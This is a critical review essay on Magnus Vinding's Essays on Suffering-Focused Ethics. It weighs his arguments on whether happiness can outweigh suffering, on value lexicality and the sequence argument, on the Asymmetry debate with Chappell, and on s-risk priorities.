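# Magnus Vinding's Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics: its arguments and practical implications

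## The book and the ideas it starts from

Magnus Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* is a free collection of 34 essays about the moral importance of suffering and how best to reduce it. Vinding is a Danish writer with a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen. He argues that preventing suffering deserves special moral priority, and that preventing extreme suffering, such as that caused by torture, deserves it most of all. He also answers philosophers who disagree and asks what a person who accepts this view should do with limited time and money.

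The weight people give to suffering relative to happiness can greatly affect what they want for the future. Someone who thinks the two count equally may want the future to hold as many happy beings as possible, while someone who gives priority to suffering may care far more about keeping a large future from containing a great deal of misery.

### Publication and contents

Vinding had already published all 34 essays separately. The opening essay, *Why I Used to Consider the Absence of Sentience Tragic*, is also a post on his blog. In August 2022 he posted his critique of the philosopher William MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. He posted an essay there about friction between altruists with different values on 1 December, and dated the book's preface the same month. In the preface, he says he collected the essays so that more people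 would find them and so that copies would survive if the original pages disappeared.

Apple Books lists *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* as a 298-page book published by Ratio Ethica on 30 December 2022. The preface is dated Copenhagen, December 2022, though some citations give the book's year as 2023.

Part I has ten essays on theory. Several dispute that enough happiness can make up for suffering, and three concern value lexicality, the relation between two bads when some amount of one is worse than any amount of the other. The eight essays of Part II reply to critics. Five answer particular philosophers (Theron Pummer, Johan Gustafsson, Richard Chappell, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill), and the rest answer general objections, such as the charge that people who refuse to trade torture against mild pain have failed to grasp large numbers. The sixteen essays of Part III are about practice,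 including cooperation with people who hold other values, the choice of causes, the case for more research, and the danger of vast suffering in the future.

Each essay stands alone, so ideas recur and no single argument runs through the book. Refuting one essay would therefore leave most of the others unaffected, but the format also means Vinding seldom has to explain which of his claims depend on which.

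Most of the essays came after Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) and extend it. The earlier book has eight chapters of argument for giving suffering priority and ten on how to reduce it. Its introduction asks the reader to imagine being offered a hundred dollars in exchange for someone else enduring an hour of the worst torture. Few people would think it defensible to accept. Vinding then reverses the case, so that giving up a hundred dollars would prevent an hour of torture. Either way, the choice is between being a hundred dollars richer in a world with more torture and a hundred dollars poorer in a world with less. He attributes our different reactions to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm we allow more leniently than harm we cause. The argument is strong for readers who judge acts by their outcomes, but those who think causing harm is worse in itself than allowing it will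 see two quite different acts. Vinding refers the reader to other philosophers on that dispute.

The collection is available free as an ebook or audiobook from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which recommends that newcomers read the 2020 book first. The Center is a think tank that researches suffering-focused ethics and how to avoid very bad futures. Vinding co-founded it in 2020 with Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks of future suffering. Vinding writes in *About* that he decided to leave in 2026 to pursue independent research.

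*Compassionate Purpose*, published in May 2026, completed what Vinding describes as a three-book series on reducing suffering. The 2020 book provides the moral foundations, *Reasoned Politics* (2022) covers politics and institutions, and *Compassionate Purpose* covers personal life. The essay collection is separate from the series and discusses at greater length questions that the 2020 book raised.

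In *Short Review on Part I*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found that the first half of Vinding's 2020 book aimed at breadth more than depth. The reader also complained that whenever an argument ran into trouble, Vinding could retreat to a less demanding version of suffering-focused ethics. Whole essays on single questions partly answer the first complaint. The second is harder to answer because the term "suffering-focused ethics" covers both demanding and undemanding views.

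### A family of moral views

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not other things also matter. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future, coined the term. Vinding likes the term because people who disagree about moral theory may still agree about what to do, and can then work together. In a general introduction to the subject, Simon Knutsson and Vinding say that views can be more or less suffering-focused, with no sharp line between those that are and those that aren't.

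Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment, a definition he takes from the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld. A runner who is enjoying a race despite sore legs feels some pain but is not suffering in this sense, because the experience as a whole is pleasant. Vinding suspects that people underestimate suffering partly because they think of such cases.

Classical utilitarianism holds that we ought to maximise total happiness minus total suffering. It treats the two as symmetric, so a unit of one cancels a unit of the other, even when they fall to different people. Negative utilitarianism holds instead that we ought to minimise total suffering. Happiness then has no weight of its own, though it can still matter a great deal as a means of reducing suffering. Vinding devotes one of the essays to this point, arguing that miserable activists burn out and put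 off possible allies.

Suppose a policy would give a million people an hour of pleasure each but subject one person to an hour of torture, and that each hour of pleasure counts for 1 and the hour of torture for 10,000. (The numbers are arbitrary, and whether such numbers make sense at all is part of the dispute.) A classical utilitarian computes 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000 and approves the policy, while a negative utilitarian considers only the 10,000 and rejects it.

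The views between them are what Knutsson and Vinding call weak negative utilitarianism, on which happiness counts but reducing suffering is generally more important. One way to model such a view is to multiply suffering by an extra weight. With a weight of 50, the torture counts for 500,000 and the policy is still acceptable; with a weight of 200, it counts for 2,000,000 and the policy is not. So two people with suffering-focused views can disagree about whether to permit the torture.

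All of these theories are purely consequentialist, but many suffering-focused views are not. A pluralist view combines a duty to reduce suffering with other duties, such as duties not to kill and to respect people's autonomy. Vinding cites Mayerfeld and the philosopher Clark Wolf as defenders of such views. The duties are prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Knutsson and Vinding also describe a stricter proposal from 1979, Ohlsson's Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs. It forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would result in someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. The principle is categorical, so no amount of benefit can override it.

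The differences are clearest in the replies to the most common accusation against suffering-focused ethics, that its adherents should want to kill people, or even destroy the world, since the dead do not suffer. A pluralist can reply that killing is wrong even when it would reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian cannot say that and has to argue from the effects of killing, on the grounds that people who stay alive can prevent suffering in others and that violence in the name of compassion would probably cause more suffering than it prevented.

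Vinding adds that classical utilitarians face the same difficulty. If the world's happiness and suffering otherwise summed to exactly zero, a naive reading of their theory would permit destroying everything to prevent one slight pain. He credits this point to the philosopher David Pearce. The point is fair, and it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from counting only welfare, but it does not solve the problem for negative utilitarians.

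The reader's complaint about retreating is therefore partly justified, at least as a warning. A reply that works for a pluralist may be useless to a negative utilitarian, and an argument for giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness does not justify ignoring happiness. Vinding is open about this in the 2020 book, where he writes that one need not accept all of his arguments to accept the practical claim that reducing suffering deserves particular importance. That claim is much weaker than his own view, which puts the reduction of extreme suffering above everything else.

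### Expected value and s-risks

The practical essays use two further ideas. The first is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one project is certain to prevent 500 hours of suffering, while another has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a million hours and otherwise achieves nothing. The first project has an expected value of 500 hours, and the second project has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 hours. Somebody who goes by expected value alone will choose the second project, knowing that it will almost certainly fail.

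An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, usually in the long-term future. The Center for Reducing Suffering states in *About us* that its main priority is avoiding such outcomes. It reasons that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs and whoever experiences it, including wild animals, invertebrates and any artificial beings that are sentient (able to have experiences). In expectation, weighting each possible future by its probability, the long-term future contains the vast majority of sentient beings. Most preventable suffering therefore lies there, and the Center judges the worst outcomes to be severe, likely and neglected enough to come first.

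In the 2020 book, Vinding cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. Vinding then imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 percent live extremely happy lives. The remaining one in a hundred million would still amount to 10²⁴ people whose lives are full of extreme suffering, far more people than the Earth could ever hold. A classical utilitarian might well judge such a future splendid, but Vinding asks whether anything could justify creating it.

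He also argues that if his hundred dollars prevented even one part in 10²⁴ of the extreme suffering in a future of that size, it would spare somebody a whole lifetime of such suffering. He calls it unclear, though not far-fetched, that a hundred dollars could do this. The arithmetic shows only how small a fraction would be enough. The strategy essays in Part III largely address whether anybody can tell today which donation would shift that fraction, and in which direction.

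### How Vinding changed his mind

Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian, and he has described the change in two places, more personally in his 2020 book. He writes that he focused mostly on happiness, rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand, and gave almost no thought to how bad suffering can get. When critics pointed out that his theory would justify torturing one person if others gained enough happiness from it, he used to reply that such an act would never be best in practice. He now calls that reply a cop-out because it doesn't answer whether the torture would be right in theory. He thinks the reply also fails in practice, since classical utilitarianism, as many people construe it, often implies that we should work to increase future happiness when we could prevent future torment instead.

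The collection's opening essay is about a more specific belief Vinding held as a classical utilitarian, that the absence of sentient life was tragic and that people ought to prevent it by creating the largest and happiest population they could. He found this conclusion counterintuitive but accepted it, mostly because he wanted to be consistent. He reasoned that death is bad, and that death merely means less sentient life exists than if the person had lived on. Failing to create a happy person has the same result, so he concluded that it must be just as bad as the end of a happy life, and that leaving a large happy population uncreated is in some ways morally equivalent to genocide. The only other consistent position he could see was to deny that death is bad, which he found too implausible.

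Vinding now compares this reasoning to a mathematical riddle in which every step looks valid but one contains an error. He thinks the error is in the assumption about why death is bad. In his view, death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves. The end of experience is not bad in itself, since experience also stops when we fall asleep, and nobody mourns that. A person who never comes into existence doesn't suffer or leave projects unfinished, so one can consistently hold that death is bad and that an uncreated life is no tragedy.

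The comparison with sleep is the weak part of this argument. Sleepers wake up, usually feeling better, so someone who values happy experience can regret death without objecting to sleep. Frustrated preferences offer a better explanation, because they show why a painless death in the night would still be bad for a person with plans. But a negative utilitarian who counts only felt suffering cannot use that explanation. On that view, the death is bad because of its effects on others, such as grief or the loss of help the person would have given.

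Vinding's conclusion does not depend on his own account of death. Many people think death is bad because it deprives someone of the good life that lay ahead. They too can say that deprivation needs a victim, and that there is no victim when a possible person never comes to exist. The essay therefore shows that one can consistently treat killing someone as very different from not creating someone.

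It does less to refute classical utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian doesn't need the comparison with death, because if happiness adds value to the world, a world with more happy people is better, other things being equal, and an empty world lacks value it could have had. To block that inference, Vinding has to challenge the idea that added happiness has value, or at least that it can make up for suffering.

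## Deciding whether happiness can make up for suffering

Classical utilitarians think that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, even when different people experience the two. Vinding calls this outweighing. He finds little argument for it in the classic defences of utilitarianism by Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, or in the modern defence by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. He thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe in outweighing.

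### The burden of proof

Suppose guards torture a man in the Colosseum while a crowd enjoys the spectacle. A classical utilitarian has to approve if the crowd is large enough. Vinding asks in what sense the crowd's pleasure outweighs the man's agony, and what justifies the claim that it does, if the man himself judges during the torture that nothing could make up for it.

Classical utilitarians can answer the request for clarification by saying that the world with both the torture and the pleasure is better than the world with neither. This doesn't require the man to get anything in return. A negative utilitarian makes a similar judgement when letting one person suffer to spare many others. Vinding thinks that judging one bad thing to be worse than another is different. Everyone agrees that a hospital should treat agony before minor ailments, and nobody believes that this cancels the pain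 of those who wait. That's true, but the person a negative utilitarian lets suffer isn't compensated either.

To justify the view that happiness can make up for suffering, classical utilitarians need to show that creating pleasure matters even for people who feel no lack of it, and that this pleasure can outweigh someone else's suffering. As Vinding says, both claims are more controversial than the claim that we should prevent suffering. But denying that happiness can ever outweigh suffering also has problems.

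Richard Ryder holds that it is always wrong to cause one individual pain merely to give another pleasure. In reply, the philosophers Leuven and Visak imagine a population whose members neither suffer nor feel particularly happy. Causing one of them brief, mild pain would give all the others blissful lives, and the one who suffered would then go back to life as before. Ryder's view implies that causing this pain would be wrong.

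Vinding objects to the wording, since people who keep "muddling on" sound mildly discontented. If they were all perfectly untroubled, he thinks, it would be much less obvious that one of them should suffer for the others' bliss. He adds that one could agree with Ryder, or say that people who want bliss but lack it have a frustrated preference, and that many frustrated preferences are worse than one brief pain. On that second view, causing the pain would be right, although nothing would make up for it.

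That last answer fails for a population that has never wanted bliss. Even with the new wording, many readers will think a million blissful lives are worth a stubbed toe. This reaction is consistent with horror at the torture in the Colosseum. Together, the two reactions are reasons to doubt both that happiness can always outweigh suffering and that it never can. Someone who accepts both judgments can still hold a suffering-focused view, as Vinding allows.

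He also uses a comparison from Mayerfeld, who imagines a drug with no drawbacks that would give people joy as intense as the agony that anaesthetic spares surgical patients. Mayerfeld judges that providing this drug would be less important than providing anaesthetic. Most people will probably agree, even though it isn't clear what it means for joy and agony to be equally intense. The philosopher Karl Popper made the point more generally when he argued that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented person happier.

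The joy drug could still matter, though. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness reaches the expected answer about the drug and can still hold that enough joy makes up for agony. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can do the same. A patient facing surgery without anaesthetic is much worse off than a contented person without the drug, so the prioritarian can explain the difference without treating pleasure and pain as different in kind.

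Vinding goes further and proposes that happiness and suffering are morally orthogonal. He draws the reduction of suffering as an arrow pointing up out of misery and the increase of happiness as an arrow pointing sideways. Moving sideways is fine, but it lifts nobody out of misery. The picture is compatible with Wolf's view that happiness is good but cannot cancel suffering, and also with the view that happiness has no value at all. It adds little as an argument, because two independent quantities can still be combined into one measure, as when a post office sets a single price based on a parcel's length and weight. Vinding must separately defend the further claim that the upward direction overrides the sideways one.

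### Whether suffering has an opposite

Vinding's most ambitious argument is about what experiences feel like. He accepts that the states people usually call positive, such as gratitude, awe, amusement and orgasm, exist and can be intense. But he denies that they have any felt property that makes them the opposite of suffering, in the way that +5 is the opposite of −5. He compares suffering with noise. An experience can get quieter until it is silent, but there is no "anti-noise" beyond silence. An experience can also contain less and less suffering until it contains none, and he thinks there is no "anti-suffering" beyond that. He invites readers to search their own experience for such a state.

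An obvious objection to the view that suffering has no opposite is that pleasure attracts us and pain repels us. Vinding answers that opposite behaviour does not require opposite feelings, and that what we approach depends on the alternatives. For example, someone may prefer ripe berries to mild hunger, mild hunger to slightly mouldy berries, and slightly mouldy berries to intense hunger. He also cites the philosopher Adam Shriver, who reads recent neuroscience as showing that pleasure and pain are two types of experience rather than two ends of one scale. Vinding suggests that so many people think suffering has an opposite because we are used to positive and negative numbers, and because pleasure often relieves hunger, worry or boredom that we had hardly noticed.

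If joy cannot outweigh suffering because the two are not opposites, it seems that suffering cannot outweigh joy either. Vinding agrees that they are not opposites but rejects this conclusion. He says that suffering is a problem for whoever undergoes it, whereas a lack of joy need not be a problem for anyone. Suffering also carries what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an "urgency of change".

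This reply makes the search for an opposite largely irrelevant. People accept a long commute for a good salary, even though the two are not opposites. The more important question is whether joy feels good in the way that suffering feels bad, and people who examine their own experience disagree about it. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced many states of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as a positive. Many other people would say that their delight in a piece of music feels good in itself.

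Introspection is good evidence of how a person's own experience seems to them, but weaker evidence that the experience lacks something, because someone who finds nothing may have been looking for the wrong thing. People's experiences may also differ, in which case conflicting reports could both be accurate and the argument would apply only to some people. Meditators have more practice at observing their minds, but many of them learned to do so in traditions that taught that pleasure is unsatisfactory, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Appealing to unnoticed discomfort cannot settle the matter, because one could describe any pleasure as relief from discomfort that nobody noticed.

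Vinding also reports a pilot study in which Metzinger asked students, at random times, whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72 percent of the time. Metzinger admits the data are not significant. Even if we take them at face value, the students would have relived more than a quarter of their moments, which counts against the view that no experience is worth having for its own sake.

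### Ending a world

If happiness cannot outweigh suffering, it may seem right to painlessly destroy a paradise to prevent one mild pain. Vinding replies that this example mixes the value of happiness with the wrongness of destruction. He prefers a case in which nobody exists yet and we could create a paradise for countless beings by making one being suffer. Declining to create that paradise seems much easier to defend than destroying an existing one. Objections to destruction can appeal to premature death, frustrated preferences, violated rights and lost knowledge, none of which is at stake when nobody exists.

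A negative utilitarian who counts only felt suffering can't use that answer. For this case, Vinding uses Pearce's example of a world whose happiness and suffering exactly balance, and concludes that the objection applies to every view on which only welfare counts. It does, but it is weaker against the classical utilitarian, who faces it only at that exact balance and would keep the paradise that the negative utilitarian would have to end. Vinding's better counterexample is that classical utilitarianism would permit killing everyone in excruciating ways if enough happier beings replaced them, whereas negative utilitarianism forbids any replacement that increases suffering.

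Vinding's third argument involves no violence. He imagines a world in which nobody wants children, robots without feelings care for the old, nobody has regrets, and everyone considers peaceful extinction the best outcome. Eventually the last person dies. Vinding asks what would be bad about this.

Anyone who thinks it very important to create happy lives must say that the loss is immense. Vinding then imagines a button that would force these people to procreate, and stipulates that nothing else could bring about a vast, happy population. In a harsher version, the button would also make everyone now alive suffer intensely for a significant part of their lives. A consequentialist must either press the button and defend forcing a whole population to have children, or refuse and seemingly concede that countless happy generations matter less than the wishes of one generation.

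Non-consequentialists can avoid this dilemma. They can think that the future lives would be enormously good and that nobody may force others to have children. Similarly, saying that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs doesn't mean that the five lives are unimportant.

A moderate consequentialist, who gives happy lives only modest value, has more difficulty. Suppose that forcing each of a million people counts as a loss of 1,000, for a total of a billion, and that each new happy life adds 1. Pressing the button becomes right once it creates more than a billion happy lives, and a vast future would contain far more. Giving happy lives less weight only raises the number required. The moderate needs a cap on the total value that new happy lives can add in order to refuse no matter how many lives are at stake. If the cap is below a billion, the peaceful extinction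 is still a loss, but not one large enough to justify the force.

Negative utilitarians face a similar case, in which everyone longs for children and a button would make them all infertile. Their view implies that they should press it if future generations would suffer more than the childless people would. Much of what is repellent about Vinding's button is therefore the coercion, which any theory that judges acts only by their results may recommend. His question about the peaceful ending does not depend on coercion, but people who already value happy lives can consistently answer that the ending is a loss.

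### Chappell and the Asymmetry

The Asymmetry is the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse while adding happy lives does not make it better. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues against a version on which we have moral reason to prevent miserable lives but none to create happy ones for their own sake. Many philosophers think common sense supports this version, but he disagrees.

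Chappell suggests that people reject the value of happy lives mainly because they fear it would oblige them to have children. But an act can be good without being a duty. Most of us think helping the global poor does good, but not that we must give them all we can, because such a duty would demand too much. Pregnancy alone arguably demands more than donating a kidney, whereas avoiding creating a miserable child is normally no great burden.

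Chappell tests this explanation with a case that involves no such burden. A colony of happy, flourishing people will come into existence in a distant and otherwise inaccessible realm unless you eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. He does accept what he calls the Weak Asymmetry, that we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones.

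Vinding replies that readers may be imagining the good that flourishing people do for others, which is hard to set aside even when we are told to. He also asks whether the colonists would experience heartbreak, failure and death. If so, eating the apple would prevent all of that, and nobody would miss the colony. If not, the example has little bearing on real children. And even if excellent lives are good in themselves, the effort spent creating them could instead go towards preventing extreme suffering.

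Chappell has the stronger argument on the theoretical question. He placed the colony out of reach to exclude its effects on others. A colony without any troubles suits his argument because the Asymmetry denies that even perfect lives add value. Leaving an apple on a tree also uses no resources that could prevent suffering. Vinding's practical point still holds, since one can accept the Weak Asymmetry and still put preventing torment well ahead of creating happy people. But Chappell also relies on a reaction to an imaginary case, and he admits that some philosophers may still find the Asymmetry intuitive.

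Defenders of the Asymmetry can also argue that perhaps interests count only if somebody exists to have them, which would explain why an uncreated person is no victim. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the Asymmetry at length, and Vinding cites his later work on conditional reasons. Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, finds a similar pattern in desires, in that nobody has reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied. It would do you no good to start craving pebbles because they are easy to find. This makes the Asymmetry look less arbitrary, though the comparison suits satisfied desires better than felt happiness, since people do have reason to acquire a taste for music if they will enjoy it.

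Chappell has since urged philosophers not to "valorize" the void, arguing that any adequate theory must rank utopia above an empty world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* replies that many suffering-focused views recognise positive value and therefore prefer a genuine utopia. The objection applies only to minimalist views, on which wellbeing is just the absence of bad things. Minimalists are indifferent between a perfect utopia and a void, and they value the void only because it contains no suffering. But if one person in the utopia suffers slightly for a minute, a minimalist who counts only suffering must prefer the void.

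Survey results do not fully support either side. MacAskill cites a 2022 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Vinding cites other findings from the same researchers. On average, participants wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they judged a population better than none. In a pilot study, 172 people considered creating a new world in which ten people would generally suffer, and the median answer was that it would need a hundred happy people for each of the ten. These ratios are evidence against giving happiness and suffering equal weight, but anyone who names a ratio has accepted that happiness can outweigh suffering. People resist that idea more when the suffering is extreme. In a small survey of 99 people by Tomasik, about 45 percent said they would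 not endure one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years.

### Whether evolution skewed our intuitions

Those who give happiness and suffering equal weight can try to explain such intuitions away. A fatal injury reduced our ancestors' expected number of offspring far more than a single mating increased it, so evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. If so, suffering may seem more important only because we have never felt equally strong pleasures. The best possible pleasure might be as intense as the worst possible suffering, and future beings might be able to feel it.

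Vinding largely accepts the point about injury and mating. But he denies that equally intense happiness and suffering would be equally important morally, because when nobody craves a bliss, its absence is not a problem for anyone, however intense the bliss would be. He adds that few of us have felt the worst suffering either, so we may underrate that too. We may also have evolved what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a readiness to favour continued existence almost no matter what. This could incline us towards theories on which a large future is good.

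These replies show that the evolutionary story does not by itself favour equal weight. They also weaken Vinding's appeal to introspection. If most people have felt neither extreme, they can't tell from their own experience that no possible joy could make up for the worst suffering.

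## Ranking severe suffering above mild, and choosing causes

Someone who doubts that happiness can make up for suffering still has to compare different kinds of suffering, since money spent on curing headaches can't also go towards preventing torture. Vinding thinks a full day of the most extreme suffering is worse than any number of mild headaches. This is a claim of value lexicality.

Many theories contain an uncontroversial version of this relation. For example, people who think that only feelings matter hold that one slightly unpleasant moment is worse than any number of neutral ones. People dispute the relation when both things are bad, because it seems that enough of the smaller bad should eventually outweigh the larger one.

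### The sequence argument

The best-known objection to lexicality is the sequence argument, which moves from extreme suffering to mild discomfort by small steps. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), Vinding adapts an example from Tomasik that starts with someone burning at 500°C for a day. Burning at 490°C for 10 days seems worse, because it is almost as hot and lasts ten times as long. Burning at 480°C for 100 days seems worse still. Each step lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and multiplies the time by ten, so after 45 steps the person spends 10⁴⁵ days at 50°C, which is merely uncomfortable.

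If every step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then 10⁴⁵ days at 50°C must be worse than one day at 500°C. Enough discomfort would then be worse than the burning, so lexicality would be false. To avoid this, a defender of lexicality seems to need two neighbouring temperatures in the sequence that feel almost the same, even though some amount of time at the hotter one is worse than any amount at the cooler one.

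Vinding's simplest answer is to distinguish temperature from experience. Anyone kept at 50°C for long enough would end up in agony, so he can accept every step and still deny that the sequence ends in mild discomfort. This answers the example but not the argument, because a critic can replace the one long exposure with 10⁴⁵ separate moments that each feel only slightly too hot. Vinding himself uses a version based on experiences in a later essay, and that version needs a different answer.

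A defender can instead base the threshold on consent. Suffering is then unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it, and one instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of bearable suffering. The same pain may be bearable for a minute and unbearable after an hour, so the threshold has no fixed temperature or duration. A defender who takes this view rejects the step from unbearable to bearable suffering, because no added duration can make the bearable suffering worse than the unbearable. But the view implies that one person's pain just past the threshold is worse than the combined pain of a billion people just short of it. Vinding replies that consent is fuzzy and probably comes in degrees, which leads to his last answer below.

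In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (2022), Vinding also considers an abrupt threshold, such as the one the philosopher Justin Klocksiem defends between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding compares crossing it to a tiny step into a new dimension. Suppose one brain circuit produces discomfort and another produces genuine pain. Even if the second circuit becomes active very gradually, some activity still differs from none. This answer also rejects a single step, the one at which the second circuit stops being active.

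Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a way to express such views in numbers. Each outcome gets two scores, and we compare the second scores only if the first are equal, much as we alphabetise words. If the first score is for genuine pain and the second for discomfort, torture might score (−1, 0) and a billion discomforts (0, −1,000,000,000), which makes the torture worse. But the faintest genuine pain, at (−0.001, 0), is also worse than the billion discomforts. Pain therefore takes complete priority over discomfort from the start, even though it may begin gradually. Separate circuits would show that pain and discomfort differ in kind, but a defender would still have to explain why the slightest pain should override any amount of discomfort.

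Vinding prefers to treat lexicality as a matter of degree. His simplest model has a hundred small steps from an extreme state, S0, to a mild one, S100. Each state is lexically worse than the next to degree 0.01, and the degrees add up, so S0 is lexically worse than S5 to degree 0.05 and than S100 to degree 1. Vinding thus rejects the assumption that lexicality must either hold or fail between any two neighbouring states, so there is no step at which it suddenly begins.

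The idea comes from Knutsson's (2021) *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, which examines whether the argument still holds when statements can be partly true. The argument remains valid under several strong restatements of transitivity, but not under weaker ones. Knutsson tentatively finds most of the strong versions implausible, but a few might be acceptable, so allowing degrees of truth is not enough to escape the argument.

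Degrees also give an agent little help in the middle of the sequence. Suppose you can prevent either one case of S0 or a billion cases of S50. In the model, it is true to degree 0.5 that S0 is lexically worse, which doesn't tell you which to prevent. If you treat S0 as lexically worse whenever the degree is above 0.5, the abrupt break returns between S50 and S51. If you multiply an infinite priority by the degree, 0.01 is already enough for S0 to override any number of cases of S1. A finite priority that grows with the degree would give usable answers, but then enough cases of S50 could be worse than S0. Knutsson leaves open what it means for something to be worse to degree one third, and he distinguishes such degrees from probabilities, so an agent can't simply put them into an expected value calculation. The guidance is clear at the two ends of the sequence, which may be enough for someone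 choosing between preventing torture and preventing mild headaches.

Another option is that each extra mild bad adds less to the total than the one before. If successive headaches add 1, ½, ¼ and so on, their total never reaches 2, so a bad that counts for 2 is worse than any number of them. This rejects the premise that a longer duration can always make up for a lower intensity. But a headache hurts just as much when a million other people already have one, and Smith objects that this view values people's wellbeing unequally. Vinding suggests that the added badness might diminish only when we compare headaches with something worse.

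He also questions whether suffering adds up like money. A hundred people with one dollar each have as much as one person with a hundred dollars, but a pain that someone rates at 100 isn't made up of a hundred mild pains, so it isn't obvious that a hundred mild pains are equally bad. Those who reject lexicality have to believe that enough mild discomfort would be worse than a day of torture, which many people find harder to accept than a sharp threshold. The sequence argument therefore doesn't refute Vinding, but it does leave him to choose between a threshold that looks arbitrary and a graded view that leaves many of the choices in between undecided.

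### Whether we misjudge large numbers

Perhaps people find lexicality attractive only because they can't imagine 10⁴⁵ of anything. Psychologists use the term "scope neglect" for our tendency to disregard the number of victims. In several studies, people gave little or no more to help a large group than a small one with the same problem.

Vinding (2022) answers in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that we also fail to grasp the intensity of suffering. Jacobo Timerman, a survivor of torture, described what he felt as "a pain without points of reference". Most of us know what mild discomfort is like and have at least a rough understanding of large numbers, so our failure to grasp extreme pain may well distort our judgment more. Vinding adds that the scope neglect studies compare more and fewer victims of the same problem and do not test trade-offs between torture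 and discomfort.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it does little to support lexicality. If we underrate torture, the correction may be to give it a larger but still finite weight, perhaps a million or a billion times larger.

Vinding also imagines someone who thinks ugly art is bad in itself but that no amount of it could be as bad as extreme suffering. Few of us would accuse this person of failing to grasp large numbers, so lexical judgements need not come from scope neglect. However, a vast amount of ugly art is much easier to dismiss than a vast number of mild headaches, because each headache hurts somebody, unlike art that nobody minds.

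### What lexical priority means in practice

In *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, Vinding (2022) argues that ranking extreme suffering above mild suffering doesn't mean ranking it above everything else, so a person who holds this view can also give great weight to rights or premature death. He is replying to the worry that someone who gives lexical priority to extreme suffering must put every resource into a few projects aimed directly at it.

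Vinding thinks that even people who care only about extreme suffering have a broad range of work to do. As the best projects receive more money and people, others become more promising. Humanity as a whole would need research in many fields, competent politics and better cooperation. An individual may not know which cause is best, and so has reason to explore several. These points show that the work would be varied, but someone who cares only about extreme suffering could justify each part of it, from mathematics to friendship, only by its contribution to reducing that suffering.

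A related worry is that mild suffering would count for nothing. Vinding replies that ignoring it could harden us to worse suffering, and that we often can't tell from outside how bad an experience is. Severe depression may not show, and a patient who wakes during surgery may look unconscious. We know even less about fish and insects. Some beings who seem to suffer mildly may therefore be suffering extremely.

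He illustrates this with a choice between two groups whose members live equally long and have their worst experiences equally often. One group has a billion small beings, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of the worst suffering. The other has a million larger beings, each with a 51 percent chance. The expected numbers of beings capable of such suffering are:

- small beings: 1,000,000,000 × 0.10 = 100,000,000
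- larger beings: 1,000,000 × 0.51 = 510,000

The small beings account for about 196 times as much expected suffering as the larger ones, although they probably can't suffer in this way at all. Someone who rounded the small beings' 10 percent probability down to zero and the larger beings' 51 percent up to certainty would choose the larger beings. The small beings' expected suffering remains greater unless the probability that they can suffer in this way is below about 0.05 percent.

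Vinding doesn't think such calculations should settle everything, because the probabilities may be badly wrong. Another reason for caution is that if the small beings all have the same kind of nervous system, they may either all be capable of the worst suffering or all be incapable of it. Helping them would then have a 90 percent chance of preventing no extreme suffering.

### Very small risks

Huemer (2010), whom Vinding cites for the worry about narrowness, asks in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* how anyone can combine lexical priority with uncertainty. If the priority applies only when the worse outcome is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. If it applies at any probability above zero, it determines every decision. Huemer's example is a donor who thinks a great work of art is worth more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living.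 Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training, so the donor would have to give everything to art schools and nothing to the poor.

A threshold seems more sensible, but risks that are each small enough to meet it can together be too large. On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer imagines a rule that courts may punish only people who are at least 95 percent likely to be guilty. The rule allows courts to punish each of two defendants who are 96 percent likely to be guilty. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent, so punishing both breaks the rule if we treat the two punishments as a single act.

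Vinding compares options by their expected amounts of extreme suffering, which in effect means comparing the first of Smith's two scores. This works well when every option carries a risk. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three cures that have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient. Using Vinding's method, the doctor would choose the last one.

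It gives implausible results when one option carries no risk of severe suffering. Suppose you could drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, with a one in a hundred million chance of a crash that leaves someone in agony. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and the headache scores (0, −1), so you must stay at home, even if the drive could cure a billion headaches.

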